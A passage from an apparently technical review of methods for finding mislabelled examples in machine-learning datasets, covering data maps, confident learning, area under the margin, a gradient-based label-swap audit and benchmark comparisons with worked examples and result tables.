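Swayamdipta and colleagues took the low number of flags as a sign that most labels were right, and that WinoGrande was cleaner than SNLI. The flags alone give noise rates of 0.08% for WinoGrande and 3% for SNLI, but the relabelling implies that about 13% of WinoGrande and 6% of SNLI is wrong or ambiguous. The samples are too small to establish which dataset is cleaner, but they show that the number of flags can be a very poor estimate of the noise rate.

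The planted errors probably explain the low recall. When someone switches the answer to an easy sentence, thousands of similar sentences contradict the new answer, and the model's confidence in it drops close to zero. Real mistakes are more common on difficult sentences, where the model's confidence may waver. In one WinoGrande sentence, Kayla dated more people at once than Betty because one of them was in an exclusive relationship. The recorded answer, Kayla, is wrong, but the example is in the ambiguous region of the map. A cut-off learned from switched easy sentences will miss many such errors.

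In a preliminary experiment, deleting the flagged examples from WinoGrande and retraining made little difference, as one would expect from deleting so few.

Other detectors use more information from training. *Learning from Training Dynamics* describes a small neural network that takes the full sequence of predictions as input. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* describes a statistic that compares the model's score for the recorded label with its highest score for any other label.

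### Human disagreement, random seeds and the choice of model

Low confidence can also mean that people disagree. Each example in SNLI's development set has labels from five annotators. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on the training and development sets together, then measured how often each annotator agreed with the majority of the other four. Agreement was high on examples with high confidence and often low on examples with low confidence. Among examples with similar confidence, variability was only weakly related to agreement. People may therefore find an example clear even if the map labels it "ambiguous" because the model's confidence varied during training. The comparison leaves out the most disputed cases, because SNLI's creators had removed examples without a majority label from this set.

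The coordinates also vary somewhat between training runs. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained five models on WinoGrande with different random seeds, which change the starting values of some of the model's parameters. The average correlation between runs was at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. They describe this as fairly stable, and it is enough to reproduce the overall pattern, but the positions of single examples are less reliable. If the values followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that roughly a third of the most ambiguous third would change from one run to the next. Averaging the coordinates over several runs would reduce this variation, but each run requires training another model.

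Developers can save time by stopping training early. Variability from a shortened training run correlated strongly with variability from a full one. They can also record predictions every few steps instead of once per epoch, as long as they ignore the first steps, when the model has hardly learned anything.

An example's place on the map depends partly on the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues also mapped SNLI with BERT-large (a predecessor of RoBERTa) and several older, weaker models. All the maps had a similar arch, but the regions were less distinct for the weaker models, and the same example could fall in different regions on different maps. A label such as "hard-to-learn" is therefore incomplete without the name of the model.

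Lago and colleagues compared RoBERTa's map of SST-5 with those of three other models, including one adapted from the much larger Llama 3.1. Most examples kept roughly the same position. When they repeated the comparison on examples written by language models, the shifts were more systematic, with some examples becoming easier and others harder depending on the model. Maps of machine-written data may therefore carry over less well from one model to another.

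The generated data also had gaps compared with human text. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produced sentiment examples whose map resembled the human one. But the map of its posts labelled with several emotions had no hard-to-learn region. Sentences it generated with their grammatical structure produced a map without an easy-to-learn region, probably because many of the structures were wrong. Explicitly prompting for ambiguous examples had no consistent effect on the maps.

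The method can also work without a neural network. In *Improving Data Quality with Training Dynamics of Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Ponti, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) applied it to models that learn from tables of data by adding one decision tree at a time. They used the predictions after each added tree instead of the predictions after each epoch. Developers can calculate these from a finished model without retraining it. Ponti and colleagues multiply confidence by correctness to get a single score, which is 0.88 for example A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. This score can distinguish two examples that both have a confidence near 0.5 when the model is usually right about one and always wrong about the other.

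### Scoring generated text

A classifier gives one probability to each label, but a generative language model produces its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.12, so a long, correct answer would look hard to learn. Developers therefore average over the tokens, and the result depends on the type of average they use.

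İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, compared two ways of averaging the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in an answer. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean, also called inverse perplexity, is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) = 0.52. A single unlikely token lowers the geometric mean more, which is useful if one wrong word spoils an otherwise correct answer. They also tried BLEU, which measures the overlap between the model's own answer and the recorded one. BLEU is slower because the model has to write out a full answer for every example in every epoch.

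They tested these measures on two datasets that a program had generated without errors. In CFQ, the model turns questions into database queries, and in COGS, it turns sentences into logical formulas. The tests combine familiar words and structures in new ways. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained from scratch on different thirds of the training data, ranked by inverse perplexity.

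| Training data | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 38.7 | 42.5 |
| Random third | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| Easy-to-learn third | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous third | 17.7 | 3.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 36.6 | 53.5 |

Here the hard-to-learn third was the most useful, and the ambiguous third was less useful than a random third. These datasets have no wrong labels, so training on the hardest examples doesn't expose a model to mislabeled ones. İnce and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, while the 2020 experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa, which had already been pretrained on a large amount of text.

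Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Cartographer*, applied the geometric mean to language models with seven billion parameters. Their aim was to choose questions in medicine, law and finance for experts to answer, and then to choose which of the answered questions to train on. They compute confidence C and variability V from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and rank examples by:

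score = 0.5 C + 0.5 V − 0.2 (|C − median C| + |V − median V|)

The first two terms favour examples that the model can learn but has not learned completely, and the last term penalises extreme values. A hard-to-learn example scores low on both C and V, so it usually drops out, whether its answer is wrong or just difficult.

Confidence and variability can't be computed until an expert has answered the question. Qin and colleagues therefore train a small separate model to predict both values from the language model's internal activations as it reads the question. Experts answer the questions with the best predicted scores, and the process repeats for five rounds. At the end, they compute the exact scores for all answered questions and train on those with the best scores.

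In medicine, experts answered 30% of the questions and the final model trained on 15%. Its average accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 48.6% when trained on a random 15% and 53.1% when trained on all the data. Most of the gain came from using the exact scores to make the final selection. When the researchers chose the experts' questions at random but made the final selection by exact score, accuracy was 51.0%. When they used the predictions to choose the experts' questions but made the final selection at random, accuracy was 48.6%.

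In finance, the method reached 77.9%, compared with 74.6% for a random selection and 58.6% for all the data. The random selection is the fairer comparison because it also did far better than the full dataset, so something other than the quality of individual examples must have lowered the score of the model trained on all the data.

### Ranking by correctness

In *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models*, Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues (2025) replaced confidence with correctness, arguing that the confidence scores of generative models are unreliable. Their method, TDRanker, fine-tunes a model for several epochs and counts, for each example, how often the model's answer matches the recorded one. People then review the examples with the lowest counts.

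To test it, they planted wrong labels in QNLI, OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions) and MELD (lines of dialogue that express anger or surprise). They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early generative model, and BERT for 20 epochs and selected the lowest-ranked tenth of the examples. The table gives the share of that tenth whose labels needed correcting.

| Dataset and planted noise | Model | Random tenth | Lowest confidence | Lowest correctness |
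|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, 10% | GPT-2 | 8% | 2% | 34% |
| QNLI, 10% | BERT | 15% | 15% | 29% |
| OpenBookQA, 5% | GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| OpenBookQA, 5% | BERT | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| MELD, 10% | GPT-2 | 9% | 15% | 42% |
| MELD, 10% | BERT | 16% | 20% | 48% |

Correctness did clearly better on QNLI and MELD, but on OpenBookQA with BERT it was no better than chance. Even in the best case, automatically deleting the selected examples would have removed more good examples than bad ones.

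The comparison with confidence may not be a fair test of data maps. Hanafi and colleagues measure the model's confidence in the answer it generates, whereas a data map measures its confidence in the recorded label. In example C, the model gives the recorded label an average probability of 0.07, so it gives the only other label 0.93. A data map places C among the most suspicious examples, but under the definition Hanafi and colleagues use, its confidence is 0.93 and it ranks among the safest. This could explain why their confidence ranking found fewer errors than random selection for GPT-2 on QNLI. Correctness does not have this problem because it compares the model's answer with the recorded label.

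Hanafi and colleagues also applied TDRanker to real conversations between people and an AI assistant. In one dataset of 600 examples, annotators had marked whether the last question made sense without the earlier conversation. A researcher found faults in 52 of the 100 lowest-ranked examples and in only one of the 100 highest-ranked. In 20 of the 52, the label was right but the question was badly written, so a check of the labels alone would have missed them. In another 13, both the label and the question were faulty. The researchers traced many of the badly written questions to particular annotators whose first language was not English.

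An exact match is too strict for tasks with free-text answers, because two good answers can use different words. In one task, the model had to rewrite a question so that it made sense on its own. Hanafi and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether the rewritten question matched the annotator's version. They counted only the last ten of the 20 epochs, so that an example learned late would still count as easy. The ranking separated faulty examples from sound ones much less clearly than in classification. In one of the two datasets, serious faults in the original questions were only 5% more common at the bottom of the ranking than at the top.

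They tested TDRanker only on small models, with at most 256 million parameters, and warn that the results may not hold for larger ones.

### Larger models and training in a single pass

All these methods work only if a model learns wrong answers more slowly than right ones. *MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025) tested this with five models for programming tasks. The researchers deliberately added errors to 5%, 10% or 15% of the training examples and tracked the loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded answer a low probability. The losses of clean and faulty examples formed two distinct groups in two small models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and in CodeLlama, which has seven billion parameters. The groups overlapped much more in StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are about as large as CodeLlama.

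When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained to classify code changes, its loss on wrongly labelled examples fell steadily from the start. Its F1 score still dropped from 58.7% to 44.8% when 15% of the labels were wrong, so errors can evidently harm a model without showing clearly in its losses. CodeLlama's loss on wrongly labelled examples rose until about the fifth epoch when there were few of them, but this rise disappeared at 15% noise. Losses may therefore be least useful for finding errors in the datasets with the most errors.

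Training in a single pass removes most of the information that a data map uses. Language models see much of their pretraining text only once, so its variability across epochs can't be measured. Losses from the first epoch alone can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues replaced 5% of the summaries in a set of program descriptions with random tokens. In the first epoch, CodeT5+ had an average loss of 1.74 on the random summaries and 2.14 on the intact ones, so a ranking by loss would have tended to flag the good examples. By the second epoch, the random summaries had the higher loss, at 0.57 compared with 0.30. CodeBERT had a higher loss on the random summaries from the start, but the gap grew from 0.50 in the first epoch to 1.95 in the tenth.

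Developers can use saved checkpoints in place of epochs, running each one over the same examples and computing confidence and variability from the results. For a pretraining dataset with billions of documents, they would have to process all the text again for every checkpoint. The results would also be harder to interpret, because some checkpoints would be from before the model trained on a given document and others from after.

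A larger obstacle is that pretraining text has no recorded label, so the only probability available is that of the text itself, which measures how predictable the text is. Thousands of spam pages written from one template would probably be easy to learn, and a page in a rare language would be hard.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, offers a similar measure without repeated epochs. The model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a problem the model always or never solves provides no training signal, so a useful dataset consists mainly of problems it sometimes solves. These resemble the ambiguous examples on a data map, but the variation is between attempts by the same model rather than between epochs. A problem with a wrong recorded answer would usually look like one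 the model can never solve.

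## How else are wrong labels found and counted?

A data map needs predictions from throughout training. People who have only the final model do not have these, and the final model's predictions can be almost useless for finding errors.

### Why the loss fails after memorisation

In a November 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S, an image classifier, on the worst version of CIFAR-10N. After two epochs, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the recorded labels in a sample of 5,000, close to the 39.4% that were actually wrong. After 40 epochs, they differed from only 0.6%, because the model had memorised the wrong labels. It now gave a cat labelled "dog" a high probability of being a dog.

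Models tend to learn patterns shared by many examples first and exceptions later. A large network has enough parameters to store the exceptions one by one, and can fit a training set even if all its labels are random. Once the network has stored a wrong label, that label has a low loss, like a correct one. In this experiment, the AUC of the loss fell from 0.98 after two epochs to 0.76 after 40.

### Confident learning

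Confident learning avoids memorisation by using only out-of-sample predictions. To get a prediction for every example, Northcutt and colleagues split a dataset into four parts and train four models, each on three of the parts. Each model then predicts the labels of the part it was not trained on. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The simplest rule would be to flag an example whenever the most probable class differs from the recorded label. This works badly if the model gives systematically higher probabilities to some classes than to others, as it may when one class is much more common. Confident learning therefore gives each class a threshold of its own:

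tⱼ = average probability of class j among the examples labelled j

An example counts as a member of class j if its probability for j is at least tⱼ. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, it counts towards the most probable of them, and if it reaches none, it does not count.

Suppose a dataset has 100 images labelled "cat" and 50 labelled "dog", and the thresholds are 0.8 for cat and 0.6 for dog. An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.65 is above the dog threshold, so it counts as a dog with a wrong label. An image labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.7 does not count as an error, even though "cat" is its most probable class, because 0.7 is below the cat threshold and is therefore a low cat probability for this model.

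Counting every image in this way gives a table called the confident joint:

| Recorded label | Counts as cat | Counts as dog | Does not count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Dog | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The next step, calibration, scales each row up to the full number of images with that label:

labelled cat: 100 × 10/80 = 12.5 errors

labelled dog: 50 × 5/45 ≈ 5.6 errors

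noise rate = (12.5 + 5.6) / 150 ≈ 12%

The 15 errors counted directly would give 10%. Calibration assumes that the 25 images left out have the same share of errors as the others with the same label. That is a guess, because the model was least certain about these 25 images.

The calibrated table also gives an estimate of the noise transition matrix. By this estimate, about 57 images really show dogs, and 12.5 of them (22%) are labeled "cat". Only 6% of the cats are labeled "dog", so someone managing the annotators could see that dogs labeled "cat" are the main problem.

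The last step is pruning, or choosing which examples to remove. Northcutt and colleagues' default rule removes the 15 images that the confident joint counted as errors. A second rule uses the calibrated numbers and removes the 12 or 13 images labelled "cat" and the 5 or 6 labelled "dog" whose recorded labels have the lowest probabilities. A third applies the calibrated numbers to each pair of classes and removes the examples where the suspected class's probability exceeds the recorded class's by the most. The second and third rules choose the same images when there are two classes but can differ when there are more. A stricter version removes only the examples that both select. The last option is the simple rule of flagging every disagreement.

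Northcutt and colleagues proved that confident learning, which assumes class-dependent noise, finds every label error and flags no correct labels if two further conditions hold. Inaccuracies in the model's probabilities must never move an example to the wrong side of a threshold, and members of a class must be more likely than any other examples to receive that class's label. Real models don't meet the first condition. When the researchers planted class-dependent errors in 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the default rule had a recall of 86–88% but a precision of only 67–70%.

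The assumption fails when errors depend on the individual image. If annotators usually label blurred trucks as automobiles, all four models will learn from those wrong labels, and their out-of-sample predictions will repeat the mistake. Heavy class-dependent noise can have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues gave 40% of CIFAR-100's images the label of one particular related class, the AUC of confident learning dropped to 0.69.

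The method also assumes that each example has exactly one true class. In ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the confident joint counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles and 433 labelled "missile" as projectiles. A missile is a projectile, so both labels can be correct. ImageNet also has two classes called "maillot", and 417 images from one were counted as belonging to the other. These counts are useful for repairing a list of classes, but they inflate the apparent number of labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged ImageNet images by hand and found that 58% had some kind of problem, including overlapping classes and photographs of several objects.

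The quality of the model also matters. For Amazon reviews, the researchers used a simple classifier that averages word vectors. It predicted five stars for the one-star review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b".

### Area under the margin

The area under the margin (AUM) makes use of the period before memorisation. Like a data map, it follows each example through training, but it compares the recorded label with its strongest rival. It uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them to probabilities:

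margin at epoch t = logit of the recorded label − highest logit of any other label

AUM = average margin over all epochs

Suppose a photograph of a bird has the label "dog". Over four epochs, its dog logit is 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its bird logit is 4, 5, 5 and 4. The margins are −3, −3, −2 and 2, so the AUM is −1.5. Early on, training on the other birds raises this photograph's bird logit. By the fourth epoch, the model has memorised the wrong label, so the label would look right if we judged it by the last margin alone.

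The margin can also separate examples that have the same confidence on a data map. A model might give the recorded label a probability of 0.30 for each of two photographs, but give the most probable other label 0.05 for the first and 0.65 for the second. The margins are then ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 1.8 and ln(0.30/0.65) ≈ −0.8. The first photograph may just be unclear, while the second is more likely to have a wrong label.

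Typical AUM values differ between datasets, so no fixed cut-off works for all. With errors planted in 40% of CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* describes a way to set the cut-off without any checked labels, by giving some examples labels that are certain to be wrong. For a dataset of N examples in c classes, developers pick N/(c + 1) examples at random and assign them to an extra, fake class. With 45,000 images in ten classes, about 4,100 go into the fake eleventh class. The model can learn these labels only by memorising them, so the images behave like mislabelled ones during training. A random label from the real classes would be less reliable, because it might correct an existing mistake.

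These images are called threshold samples. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of their AUM values, and the method flags every other example at or below it. To limit memorisation, training stops before the first scheduled reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), usually about halfway through a normal run. A second run uses different threshold samples so that it can check the images used as threshold samples in the first. Together the two runs take about as much computing as one normal run.

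The method had a precision and recall of at least 90% on image datasets with high rates of planted uniform noise. It works less well when most errors go in one direction. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", the model learns to give any bird a probability of about 0.6 for bird and 0.4 for dog. A mislabelled bird then has a margin of about ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.4. A threshold sample has a probability of about 1/11 for its fake class, and if one real class gets the rest, its margin is about −2.3. Most of the mislabelled birds are therefore above the cut-off. In tests with such errors, recall was high at a noise rate of 20% but poor at 30% and 40%.

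The number of flags is not a good estimate of the noise rate either. AUM flagged 10.7% of Clothing1M, where about 38% of the labels are wrong. On a subset of 100,000 images, it flagged 16.7%. The subset is unlikely to have been much noisier than the whole, so the share flagged probably depends on dataset size.

### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues developed a method for cases where only the final model is available and it has already memorised its errors. It uses the gradient of each example, which lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each of the model's parameters. Memorising a label makes the gradient much smaller but largely preserves its pattern. The researchers therefore remove its size:

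q(y) = |g(y)| / (sum of all entries of |g(y)|)

Here g(y) is the example's gradient when its label is y, and q(y) is its gradient allocation. With three parameters, a gradient of (4, −1, 5) gives an allocation of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). If memorisation shrinks the gradient to (0.004, −0.001, 0.005), the allocation stays the same. For ViT-S, Li and colleagues used about 2.95 million parameters from the last four blocks.

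The allocation depends on both the content of the image and its label. A cat with the label "dog" combines the content of one class with the label of another, so its allocation is not typical of either. If the label changes to "cat", the two match again. The label-swap audit tests for this in four steps:

1. Compute the average allocation μ of each class, using the recorded labels.
2. For each example, compute the margin m(y) = cos(q(y), μ of class y) − highest cos(q(y), μ of any other class).
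3. Change the label to the other class whose average was closest, and compute the allocation and margin again.
4. Flag the example if its margin is higher with the new label.

For instance, the mislabelled cat's allocation might have a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the dog average and 0.82 to the cat average, a margin of −0.02. If the image were labelled "cat" instead, the similarities might be 0.93 to the cat average and 0.78 to the dog average, a margin of 0.15. The audit would flag the image and propose "cat" as its label. The audit needs no cut-off or checked labels. In CIFAR-10N, it proposed the true class for 77–93% of the wrong labels.

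Li and colleagues tested the audit on two image models that had memorised 99–100% of their wrong labels. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, gradient allocations gave an AUC of 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.73–0.76 for the loss and for two scores based on the size of the gradient. The audit also reached an AUC of 0.94 on the related-class errors in CIFAR-100, which had reduced confident learning to 0.69. However, developers who have saved an early checkpoint may not need the audit, because the loss after two epochs had an AUC of 0.98 on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, higher than the audit of the final model.

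Results for text were weaker. Across nine combinations of dataset and language model, the audit had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the loss. On most text tasks with planted errors in about 40% of labels, the audit flagged only 1–12% of examples after memorisation.

The owner of a private dataset can run most of the audit and send an outside auditor only a few numbers per example, 24 if there are ten classes. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the images from these numbers. It identified the right image among 1,000 candidates 0.67% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The auditor could therefore learn little about most images from the numbers, but there is no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

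### From flags to a noise rate

The simplest estimate of the noise rate is the share of examples that a method flags. This share is related to the true rate by an exact formula:

share flagged = true noise rate × recall / precision

If a method has as many missed errors as false alarms, recall equals precision and the estimate is correct. A method with few false alarms and many missed errors gives an estimate that is too low. The table shows the percentage of labels that the label-swap audit and confident learning each flagged. Both used ViT-S and the same 5,000 examples from each dataset.

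| Labels | Truly wrong | Audit after 2 epochs | Audit after 40 epochs | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 16.5 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4 | 38.8 | 28.9 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 58.4 | 59.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 0.0 (assumed) | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3 | 40.3 | 19.2 | 34.7 |
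| Food-101N | 19.2 | 36.1 | 13.1 | 19.8 |

After 40 epochs, the audit's estimate of the wrong-label rate is too low for all the noisy datasets, and for CIFAR-100N it is less than half the true rate. More than a third of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N give a class closely related to the true one, such as another kind of tree, and the audit found only 28% of these. After two epochs, the estimates are accurate for CIFAR-10 but too high for Food-101N and the original CIFAR-100, because the model has not yet learned many of their correct labels and the audit flags some of these too. Users can check for this problem by looking at the model's accuracy on its training labels.

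Confident learning's estimate of the noise rate in Food-101N is almost exactly right, but only 46% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The formula implies that it missed about half of the real errors, and the false alarms happened to offset them in the total. A method can therefore estimate the noise rate accurately without correctly identifying which labels are wrong.

### Retraining and cost

Li and colleagues also removed the flagged examples and retrained each model. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy image settings, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. Large gains on the noisiest datasets account for much of this average. With 60% uniform noise, accuracy rose by 28–47 points, but for ViT-S on CIFAR-10N's majority-vote labels, it rose only from 94.6% to 96.3%. The original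 models had trained well past their best test accuracy, so stopping earlier might have achieved part of the gain.

For the eleven noisy settings with ViT-S, retraining gave nearly the same average accuracy after the audit (90.2%) as after confident learning (90.3%). The audit's flags were more precise (94% compared with 85%), but confident learning came closer to the true noise rate. On average, the number of examples it flagged was 93% of the number of errors, compared with 74% for the audit.

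Auditing all 50,000 training images took 146 seconds. Confident learning needed about 23 minutes on the same kind of chip to train the four extra models that provide its predictions for those images, so the audit was about nine times faster. Auditing only 5,000 images took 14 seconds, about a hundredth of the time confident learning needed for the full set. The audit also requires a trained model, which took roughly half an hour to produce.

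### Comparing the detectors

Developers of a method choose the datasets, models and measures used to test it, so independent comparisons are more informative. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, October 2025) compared detectors in 17 scenarios, ten with images and seven with tabular data. Each method had to flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, and its score was the percentage of wrong labels it missed. Precision and recall are therefore equal, so a method that misses 10% of the wrong labels has 90% precision and 90% recall.

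The most consistent method was a new combination of two existing ones. It averages the probabilities over all epochs, as a data map does, and then compares the recorded label with its strongest rival, as AUM does:

suspicion = ln(highest average probability of any other label) − ln(average probability of the recorded label)

The table gives the percentage of errors missed in seven of the image scenarios. In paired noise, all the errors in a class go to one other class. The figures for confident learning use its default rule.

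| Dataset and noise rate | Averaged probabilities with margin | AUM | Data-map confidence | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise, 20% | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, paired noise, 20% | 6.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100, paired noise, 20% | 17.7 | 22.2 | 41.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote, 9% | 23.4 | 23.9 | 25.2 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst, 40% | 12.6 | 13.1 | 15.4 | 27.8 |
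| Clothing1M, 38% | 28.4 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 35.1 | 37.7 | 33.1 | 66.3 |

The combined method performed best outright in only four of the 17 scenarios. It was usually close to the best in the others, but on a tabular dataset of fetal heart recordings it missed 30.6% of the errors, while the best method missed 20.9%. AUM performed best in all four image scenarios with uniform noise. In three of the four real image datasets, even the best methods missed about a quarter to a third of the errors, and the same share of the labels they flagged were correct.

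Confident learning's rules determine how many examples to flag, so fixing that number could put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the number of flags that confident learning produced. On Food-101N, confident learning missed 68.1% of the errors, compared with 40.5% for averaged probabilities with a margin.

These results look much worse for confident learning than those of Li and colleagues, and differences in training probably explain part of the gap. Pickler and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out data was highest, usually before the models had memorised many errors. Out-of-sample predictions then have little advantage, and making them leaves each model with less data to learn from. On three of the tabular datasets, where the models had memorised many errors, out-of-sample predictions helped methods that use a single checkpoint.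 Li and colleagues also started from a model already trained on ImageNet, which should give better predictions than the small networks that Pickler and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR.

An earlier benchmark, *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), also ranked confident learning last. It tested four detectors on 17 datasets of images, text, time series and tables, with four types of planted noise at rates of up to 40%. SimiFeat, which compares each label with those of the most similar examples, did best. CINCER, which looks for a training example that contradicts a suspicious label, did nearly as well, and AUM came third. Uniform errors were among the easiest to detect, while class-dependent and instance-dependent errors were much harder.

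This benchmark's scores are hard to interpret because they average the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for correct labels, weighting each by its number of examples. A detector that never flagged anything would score about 97 at a noise rate of 2%, 85 at 10% and 45 at 40%, or 76 on average. Under uniform noise, AUM scored between 73 and 76 on every dataset, so it may have flagged almost nothing on most of them. SimiFeat's score of 76.7 on CIFAR-10 was hardly better. Confident learning scored 45.6 there, probably because it flagged far too many correct labels. It did worst on Crop, a set of satellite measurements of farmland, with a score of 16.3. The classifiers were poor on this dataset even without planted errors, and a poor classifier mispredicts many correctly labelled examples. Goswami and colleagues deliberately did little tuning, because users who don't know where the errors are cannot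 tune a detector.

Neither benchmark checked flags by hand on text with natural errors. Sweeney's master's thesis, *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data* (2021), did so for MultiNLI, using RoBERTa-large. For the data map, Sweeney flagged every example with confidence below 0.05 over 12 epochs. For confident learning, she trained four models and used Cleanlab, Northcutt and colleagues' open-source software. The third method was an ensemble of ten simple classifiers, which flagged an example if most disagreed with its label.

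Each method flagged around 20,000 of the roughly 400,000 examples, and the three lists had about half of their examples in common. One annotator then relabelled a random sample from each list without seeing the recorded labels. The data map had the highest precision, followed by Cleanlab and then the ensemble. All three methods flagged the label "neutral" about twice as often as the other labels.

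This comparison does not measure recall, because the annotator judged only flagged examples. A second annotator might also have disagreed with the first on many sentences. The ensemble may have been at a disadvantage because its classifiers used features from a model fine-tuned on the whole dataset, including the wrong labels. The high rank of data maps still agrees with the 2025 benchmark, in which data-map confidence missed fewer errors than confident learning's default rule in all seven scenarios in the table above.

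The following table compares the requirements, results and computing costs of the main methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data map | Probability of the recorded label after each epoch | Confidence and variability of each example | One training run |
| Confident learning | Out-of-sample probabilities for all classes | Flags, likely true classes and an error rate for each pair of classes | Usually four or more extra training runs, then under a minute |
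| AUM with threshold samples | Logits from each epoch and a fake class | A ranking and flags | Two half-length training runs |
| Averaged probabilities with margin | Probabilities for all classes from each epoch | A ranking, without a cut-off | One training run |
| Label-swap audit | The final model and its labelled training examples | Flags, proposed labels and a noise rate that is often too low | About 2.5 minutes for 50,000 small images, once the model exists |
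| SimiFeat | Features from a separate, already trained encoder | Flags and proposed labels | No training on the dataset |

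## Can these methods tell a wrong label from a hard example?

Suppose a collection of handwritten digits contains a one mislabelled "7" and a real seven written in a rare style. Midway through training, a classifier may give the label "7" a probability of only 0.1 for both images. They then have the same low confidence on a data map, and the classifier learns both late. But a curator should correct the first image's label and keep the second image.

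Many of the scores that researchers use to find suspicious examples can be high for hard examples as well as mislabelled ones. One of them, EL2N, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns that ambiguous but correctly labelled examples can score as high as mislabelled ones, so a simple cut-off may discard both. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) reports that the hardest correctly labelled images had losses about as high as the mislabelled ones early in training, but that their loss fell steadily while the loss on mislabelled images moved erratically. This difference may not appear in every model. In the programming experiments of Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder's loss on wrong labels also fell steadily.

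### A benchmark with eight kinds of hard example

Seedat and colleagues tested thirteen methods in over 14,000 setups, varying the dataset, the model, the random seed, and the kind and share of hard examples. They mainly used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, because both have very few label errors of their own. They then altered a known share of the images or labels in one of eight ways:

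| Kind of hard example | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Uniform error | Any wrong label, chosen at random |
| Asymmetric error | A wrong label, with some more likely than others |
| Instance-dependent error | The label of a similar class, such as "7" for a one |
| Near outlier, noisy | Random noise added to the image |
| Near outlier, new texture | A filter that changes the image's texture |
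| Far outlier | A CIFAR-10 photograph among the digits, or the reverse |
| Atypical, shifted | The image moved so that part of it is cut off |
| Atypical, zoomed | The image magnified to twice its size |

Far outliers and uniform errors were easy to detect, while atypical images and instance-dependent errors were much harder. Methods that follow the model's predictions through training performed best across all kinds, including asymmetric errors. These methods are data maps, area under the margin (AUM), and Data-IQ, a variant of data maps that measures uncertainty differently. Differences between methods of the same type were not statistically significant.

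Other methods did well only in particular cases. Prototypicality, which measures how far an image's embedding is from the average of its class, did very well on instance-dependent errors. GraNd, which uses the size of the gradient, did well when hard examples were rare but fell behind when they were common. All the methods got much worse as the share of hard examples approached half.

The "instance-dependent" errors were simpler than real ones. In the tutorial for the researchers' software, a fixed list pairs each class with one or two similar classes. Every mislabeled "1" becomes a "7", whatever the image looks like, so the noise is class-dependent. Human errors that cluster on blurred or unusual images could be harder to find.

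The benchmark also does not test whether a method can separate wrong labels from atypical examples. It introduces one kind of hard example at a time and counts a method as successful if it ranks the altered examples as hard. A method that succeeds on both wrong labels and atypical images gives both suspicious scores, so it would mix them up in a dataset that contained both. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot show which kind of hard example a dataset contains.

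### Forgetting on a second half of the data

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) propose a way to separate wrong labels from hard examples. They split a dataset into two random halves and train a model on the first half until it predicts every recorded label, including the wrong ones. They then continue training on the second half only. For each example in the first half, they measure the forgetting time, which is the epoch after which the model never again predicts the example's recorded label.

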